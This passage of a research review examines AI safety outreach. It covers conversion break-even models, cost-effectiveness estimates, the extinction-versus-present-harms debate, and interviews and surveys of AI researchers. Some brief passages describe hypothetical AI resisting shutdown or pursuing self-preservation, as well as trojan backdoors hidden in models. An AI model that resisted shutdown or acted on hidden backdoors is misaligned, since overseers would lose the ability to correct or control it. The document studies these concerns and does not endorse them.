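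*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) covers a longer period, using a dataset of events such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 (about six of nine) to 6% in 2024 to mid-2026 (about five of roughly 82), while technical safety rose to about 60%. Foundations and strategy became a small part of a much larger field, but these counts do not show that the amount of such work shrank. The counts also partly reflect how thoroughly the dataset's author searched for recent events.

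Agent foundations, which Critch rated the most educational of his ten areas, faded. The only event the dataset records for it after 2021 is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the area began, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes the decline to donors losing interest in abstract theory after large language models arrived. Outreach may have contributed by bringing in people who knew how to experiment on these models, but donors could have lost interest without it.

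The conference papers show a similar imbalance. Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 657 were about interpretability, 27 about agent foundations and 9 about AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a system has bad goals. Much safety research never goes to a conference, so the true imbalance may be smaller. Counts like these can't separate the effect of outreach from the effect of the new models.

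### How many contacts have to convert?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when outreach is worth the time it takes. Suppose each contact with an outside researcher takes 20 hours that a specialist would have spent on core work. Suppose also that a convert, meaning someone who changes their work as a result, contributes 3,000 hours over the following years, roughly two years of full-time research, and that each of those hours is worth half an hour of core work because converts are less experienced or choose less important problems. A convert is then worth 3,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 core hours, so outreach breaks even when 20/1,500, or 1.3%, of contacts convert.

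If only 750 of the convert's hours come before the work must be done, the threshold rises to 20/375, or 5.3%. In the earlier made-up example, 3 of the 100 security researchers at a talk changed their work. At 20 hours per contact, that 3% rate would be more than enough if 3,000 hours were available, but too low if only 750 were.

Outreach also takes up specialists' time if researchers relabel their existing work as AI safety research. Suppose one contact in ten does this, and specialists then lose 100 hours to reviews, meetings and grant decisions on each relabelled project. This adds an average of 10 hours per contact, raising the total from 20 hours to 30.

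| Hours a convert adds | Value compared with core work | Break-even rate | Break-even rate with relabelling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 750 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 750 | 0.1 | 26.7% | 40.0% |

Someone who agrees with Wentworth might expect the cases in the lower half of the table, since converts who work on easy problems add little. If their work mainly improves capabilities and makes disaster more likely, its value is negative and no conversion rate is high enough to justify the outreach.

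The 20-hour figure is just as uncertain. A specialist who spends 40 hours preparing a talk for 100 people uses 0.4 hours per contact, which lowers the first threshold to under 0.03%. Fewer people will probably convert after a talk than after 20 hours of individual attention, and more may misunderstand. An organiser who doesn't do safety research could take on much of the work, and that share would use no core hours.

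However, if each convert needs 200 hours of mentoring from a specialist, the 1.3% threshold rises only to 1.5%, but the 5.3% threshold rises to 11.4%. With little time left, it therefore makes sense to prefer people who can start work without much training.

The calculation also omits changes in norms. A few hundred newcomers can change what a field publishes and whom it hires, which affects the core researchers' work. Funding for that work could rise or fall, because newcomers compete for grants but may also attract money that would never have gone to AI safety. The calculation assigns no value to people who don't convert but later review a paper fairly or advise a government. It also treats all converts as equal, though one as influential as Ilya Sutskever might matter more than hundreds of others.

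### The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, commissioned a much more detailed set of models in 2023. Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year, roughly a year of work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness (making AI withstand inputs designed to fool it). The models multiplied each participant's research time by weights for job, ability, productivity and topic relevance, adjusted for the chance of leaving AI research, and reduced the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. They then compared the total over a career with and without the programme.

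*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applied the method to students, and a companion analysis covered professionals. These were some of the results, with directly funding a talented scientist for comparison:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlas Fellowship for students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
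| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One scientist funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Trojans are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. The analysts assumed that after the prize, 2% of the research by participating scientists, professors and PhD students would shift towards the topic. They noted that this could mean everyone shifting slightly or a few people switching completely. The second case resembles a 2% conversion rate, which lies between the 1.3% and 5.3% thresholds above.

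The social did so well partly because it was cheap and attracted professors, each valued at ten scientists in the models. A commenter who examined the code found an assumption that one evening would make attendees' research about 25% more relevant (from 0.206 to 0.257 on the models' scale), which is a lot to expect. The analysts had based their relevance figures on what practitioners believed, and acknowledged that this method was not robust. Switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a result more than a thousandfold.

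Adjusting for delay, productivity and people leaving the field cut the estimates for all three professional programmes by a factor of about 14 but barely changed their order. Delay was the most important of these adjustments.

These models are less informative about dilution. They valued staff time at average wages, even for the few people who could do a given piece of core work. The published examples for professionals valued irrelevant research at zero or slightly more, so they could not account for harm from drawing people into capabilities work. The analysts recommended testing future programmes better by comparing participants' research before and after taking part with that of similar people who did not.

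## Do extinction warnings and present-day concerns compete for attention?

AI ethics researchers study the harm AI does to particular people and groups, for example through biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Many of them think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, a safety specialist who approaches them about existential risk is asking them to help with something that damages their own work. Some people who worry about extinction complain that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction risk.

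### The distraction argument and its mirror image

The dispute intensified in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, replied that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The essay argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the feared result "deferred justice", because fairness would have to wait until someone had dealt with a speculative future danger.

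Other critics are more concerned about who benefits from extinction warnings. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation. The linguist Emily Bender argued similarly in May 2026 that companies' warnings direct attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

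Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that companies call their systems superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. Two days earlier, President Trump and AI executives had signed a set of voluntary safety standards. She called this sort of thing "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules it wants. Her claim could be true even if the public worried equally about every danger, so studies of public attention can't test it.

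The argument also has supporters outside AI ethics. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that constant attention to such scenarios had made matters worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI used in war.

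*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial from the other side, objects that such critics want to set extinction aside, or treat it as a distant concern, in favour of immediate risks. Some people who want to halt AI development add that a halt would also delay many present harms, whereas making a chatbot less biased does nothing about a system that escapes human control. They fear that people who see bias as the real problem will take money and talent away from core priorities. Engineers have a more practical complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model.

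When people pay more attention to one danger from AI, they could be paying less to subjects unrelated to AI rather than to other AI dangers. A frightening story about AI could also make people more worried about AI in general. Both sides tend to assume instead that attention to one AI danger comes at the expense of another.

### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 different people.

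In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

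These are the estimated effects of reading the headlines about existential risk:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
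| Capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
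| Impact of immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values account for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. By that standard, the headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it.

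The result that best supports the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small rise instead, which suggests the fall was due to chance, at least among Americans. It had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

Ratings are also a fairly weak test of whether two concerns compete, since someone can give both of them a 9. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, which force a choice, but the article bases its conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Reading five headlines is very different from following a year of news coverage. The hypothesis covers only one direction, so the result doesn't show whether stories about bias make people less worried about extinction.

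The larger limitation is that the participants were members of the public, so the study does not measure how researchers divide their time or how funders divide their money. A foundation's staff might worry just as much about bias after reading about extinction and still have to split one budget between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the finding counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* was more cautious than the paper's title. She said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

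### Grants and laws after the 2023 warnings

A review from the end of 2023 provides some older evidence about institutions. It found little sign that attention to extinction had reduced attention to current harms. The reviewer worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety side.

Grants to prominent AI ethics groups grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual value from $114,000 to about $443,000. Gebru's research institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms.

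In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later that month, nevertheless covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits her argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms.

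The review also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates are causal only if nothing except general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which is hard to believe.

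Nobody knows how much money AI ethics groups would have received without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT had just made every AI topic more prominent, so these groups could have gained money and still received less than they otherwise would have. Still, the record persuaded at least one well-known critic, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI. He said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and he had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

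### Messages about jobs and children

Some people who worry about extinction have concluded that campaigners should talk to the public about present harms instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise people around these harms and use the pressure to get laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. All four authors work in or close to advocacy: two at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and the others at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They therefore had reasons to favour the kind of campaign whose messages they were testing.

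In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. On average, each person saw each message about three times. The message tests that MacAskill cited in 2022 were not about AI.

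Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method makes people choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But it measures only relative preference, so even the least popular message might persuade more people than silence would. The messages people say would make them sign a petition may also differ from those that actually would. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can greatly affect a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

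The plan also depends on how governments respond to public pressure. Suppose the public demands action after a teenager who had confided in a chatbot dies by suicide. Legislators could require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, and regulators could later apply the same rules to more dangerous systems. Or legislators could set an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such campaigns could stall at this point. They also acknowledge that their explanations of why extinction messages fail rest on psychological research into other subjects.

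### How much do the two communities work together?

Experts' concerns do not divide neatly into extinction risks and present-day harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). The question covered only the period to 2030, so experts who expect the worst dangers later might have answered differently about a longer period.

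The two research communities collaborate less than this overlap in concerns might suggest. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of these, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field.

Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates this divide somewhat. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors look alike partly because they share the keywords of any paper they wrote together. Individual researchers also mix the subjects more than the 9.5% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields.

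Roytburg and Miller also consider the links between the fields fragile, because a few people hold them together. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from the whole network's dependence on its best-connected authors rather than from the divide between the fields. The distances between researchers are better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

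Subjects relevant to both extinction risk and present-day concerns are easier to find than papers that address both. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest, which included the few papers directly about existential risk, dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that presenting AI safety as a project to prevent extinction excludes researchers who came to it for other reasons. They also think it could make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures.

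Their evidence for a broad field depends partly on their search, which looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. People can also agree that a subject counts as safety but still disagree about its value. Much of this literature is about robustness, and Critch rated one major branch of robustness research very low for helpfulness.

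Some critics of extinction talk have joined projects with "AI safety" in the title. In 2023 the AI accountability researcher Deborah Raji said that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start work on immediately. Two years later she co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) with staff from Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the industry.

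The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned about extinction. They also include Narayanan and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who has questioned who sets the terms of AI safety. Narayanan and Nelson also helped write the first edition, published in January 2025. Roytburg and Miller complain that this edition still largely neglected bias and fairness, so including people like Narayanan and Nelson does not guarantee that their field's concerns get much space.

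## Do arguments change AI researchers' minds and their work?

Most AI researchers belong to neither the safety community nor the ethics community. Several people have presented them with the arguments about extinction and recorded their responses, and others have surveyed thousands of researchers about how dangerous they think AI is.

### Gates's 97 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from 2021 submissions to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and other people recommended the remaining five. Researchers could decline the invitation, but this method is still much better than interviewing whoever comes to a lecture. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports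 that before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

Each of Gates's interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when AI might be able to do every human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, and then presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. The first was that they will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals.

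About 75% of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AI this general. Of these, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years and 40% thought it would take 50 to 200, although some gave more than one answer. Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading there.

The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Some who disagreed thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it before release. Others said nobody would give a system a goal that led to such behaviour, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so for many this was probably their first serious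 discussion of the subject.

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Twenty-four (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. But Gates added the question only in later interviews and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 researchers had changed their minds, the share for the whole group would be 25%.

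Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it had caused them to do something new at work.

With so many replies, there is little reason to worry that only enthusiasts answered. A bigger problem is that Gates had no comparison group and relied on people to judge what had influenced them. PaLM and DALL-E 2, which had alarmed some software engineers, both appeared in April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up. A researcher who became more worried that summer may have credited the interview with a change that the new systems caused. A lasting effect on beliefs could also mean that a researcher understands an argument better but still rejects it.

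If the 15% who did something new had all moved into safety research, they would be well above the 5.3% threshold in the earlier break-even model. But doing something new at work could be as minor as raising the subject in a lab meeting. None of these people had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates found strange. Most of the actions may have been small, or people may be bad at predicting what they will do.

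Of the 55 people who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or better incentives. The others often said that the problem wasn't theirs to address, that they would need to see examples in current systems, or that they were too far from the relevant research.

Even a small effect might justify the time spent, because the interviews took only 65 to 97 hours, or five to eight hours for each person who reported a new action. These figures exclude recruitment, preparation and analysis.

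Gates also tried to predict which researchers a conversation would affect, and mostly failed. Neither a researcher's forecast of when general AI would arrive nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind, which correlated at 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later. Nobody who had said "no" reported a new action at work.

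People who thought general AI would never arrive rarely reported changing their minds. However, nine of the 30 who said at some point in the interview that it never would also estimated when it would arrive. In the four cases that Gates checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, so some people may have changed their minds without noticing.

The interviewer may matter as much as the arguments. In notes on 11 of the conversations (*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*), Gates (2022) warned young effective altruists against treating researchers as a crowd of easily influenced future recruits. Gates thought changing minds takes careful effort tailored to the individual, and that being friendly, knowing the arguments and having a Stanford position had all helped. A less skilled interviewer would probably get less than 51%.

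### Agreement without a change of work

Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety during his master's degree and PhD, mostly with PhD students. He counted everything from short chats at a poster to long discussions and invited talks, and he didn't systematically follow up with people. His account is therefore less reliable than Gates's study, but it covers several years.

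Most people were more open than Hobbhahn expected. They asked questions and wanted to know how they could help, and he found the conversations much easier than three years earlier. One of his explanations was that AI had become capable enough for people to picture the danger, which is what Critch predicted. But he also suspected that he had become better at explaining the problem, that people trusted him more now that he was a PhD student, or that he had lowered his standards for a good conversation. The field had also improved its technical explanations and gained some respected academics whose work he could cite. With so many changes at once, his experience can't show how much of the difference was due to the technology.

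Many people he spoke to had a strong intuition that AI is just a tool, and found deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much more plausible than unintended harm. After some discussion, they usually agreed that unintended harm was less far-fetched than it had first sounded.

Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He suggested that their status depends on their current field, that they had little reason to defer to a student, and that they had seen many waves of AI hype fade. But he had spoken to only a handful of professors, and larger samples don't show this pattern. In Gates's interviews, researchers who accepted the arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of publications and citations. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, although Gates tested many such relationships and some would appear by chance. *Thousands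 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that seniority had little effect on estimates of how likely AI is to end extremely badly. This evidence gives little reason to avoid senior researchers.

Hobbhahn was most discouraged to find that people rarely changed what they did, even when they agreed that the problem was serious and knew they could contribute. They had good reasons, since PhD students need publications to get postdoc positions, and many academics saw AI safety as a small field that was too abstract or not quite serious. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people and settled for explaining why some researchers worry, and he recommended that others do the same. He knew of people who had entered AI safety because of a conversation with him, but he didn't say how many.

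A blog post called *AI Safety* describes a similar conversation from the other side. The writer had answered a call from Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers and activists, for people who had used ChatGPT but didn't see how AI could take control from humanity. The writer thought the format was great because Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments and tried to find out which premises seemed implausible.

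The writer agreed with their description of the current world but remained sceptical about extinction. To the writer, the arguments seemed to rest on philosophy and raise few questions that observation could settle, and humans were very bad forecasters. The writer later read Richard Ngo's introduction to the subject and found it even-handed, but still disputed some of its claims. For instance, the writer doubted that a mind free of some human limits would necessarily be much more capable, since other limits might matter more.

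This is only one self-selected person, but the example shows that someone can be very willing to listen without agreeing. The writer had little experience with the philosophical questions and so gave weight to experts' views. A survey of AI researchers might persuade someone like this more than another argument would.

### Does knowing the concepts make researchers worry?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Field contacted 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. According to the paper's abstract, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although the figure in its results is 77%.

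Agreement with this statement is a weak measure of how worried people are. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. If these percentages describe the same people, at least 20% of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. Those views are compatible, but few people who hold both are likely to change their research.

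Field also tested how well people knew four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those familiar with the term, 15% thought we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

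Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching researchers these concepts should make them more concerned. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same correlation even if the reading changed nobody's mind. The correlation of −0.23 is also fairly weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

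The safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could account for most of this correlation. Most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Field measured familiarity with instrumental convergence from 0 to 4. If the safety researchers also scored 2.4 points higher on this scale, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 (both figures are invented but plausible), the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.23 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within each group.

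Researchers can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many had apparently reached this view without the safety literature, so an outreach programme that taught them its vocabulary would not necessarily tell them anything new.

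Field's survey included a better test of persuasion. Each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and answered questions about their beliefs before and afterwards. One text, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained why advanced AI could be difficult to control. Another was Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction.

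People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Russell's text received the best ratings, though it didn't clearly change more minds than the others. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and several objected to extending trends on a graph into the future. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, which is very different from an hour with an interviewer who can respond to objections. Still, the experiment was the only part of Field's survey that could have shown that information makes researchers more concerned.

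### Did researchers become more worried as AI improved?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

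These are results from the first three rounds, as Grace and colleagues report them, with the total number of respondents from AI Impacts:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
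| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median estimate of an extremely bad outcome did not rise. A separate survey in 2019, which drew on the same two conferences as the 2016 round, found a median of 2%. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ChatGPT appeared and many leading scientists signed the statement on extinction. Researchers seem to have decided over that period that very powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while their average estimate of an extremely bad outcome fell.

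This counts against a simple version of Critch's forecast, in which more capable AI makes researchers expect a catastrophe. But support for safety research grew from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, with nearly all of the increase coming before ChatGPT. The median chance researchers gave to an extremely good outcome also halved between 2016 and 2022. Someone can want more safety research without raising their estimate of extinction risk, perhaps because they see more ordinary problems that it could prevent.

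The gap Hobbhahn noticed between agreeing and acting also appears in the 2023 answers. Grace and colleagues described Russell's concern that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. 55% believed that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, which may make some of them reluctant to listen.

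AI Impacts has since published a fourth round, carried out in 2024. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Opinion may have changed more in recent years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how far opinion moved. But much more capable systems appeared between them, and Critch would have expected support for slowing down to rise.

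### How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Asking when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, moved the date from 2047 to 2116, even though the two achievements are nearly the same.

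Questions about extinction have similar problems. In 2023, 47% of people asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power gave it at least a 10% chance. Among others, who were asked only about such outcomes resulting from humans failing to control AI, 51% did. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the higher figure shouldn't be read as a careful calculation. People with little practice in such estimates can do far worse. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

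Some researchers object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American that many had an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He has a point about the question on long-run outcomes, which requires respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, even if they think it never will. Such a person could answer 5% and believe the real danger is close to zero. But other questions on extinction didn't require that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%.

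Wording matters less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical. A bias that is the same in every round can distort the results of each survey without creating a false trend. But the people who answer can change from round to round. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, which is fairly normal for a large survey of specialists.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think worried researchers did not distort the survey results much. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so probably did not take part out of fear of AI, gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else.

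Opposition like Dietterich's would also need to be fairly common to change the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If some people refused to answer because they thought the danger was negligible, and the other non-respondents had the same range of views as the respondents, the refusers would have to make up more than about 16% of non-respondents to bring the median below 5%. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about 10% had declined because of their opinions, and AI Impacts thought even this was probably too high. Nobody has tested whether the other non-respondents resemble the respondents.

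The fall in the average estimate between 2022 and 2023 is less certain, because only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it. If less worried people were more likely to drop out that year, the 2022 answers would have been too pessimistic, and some of the apparent fall would not be real.

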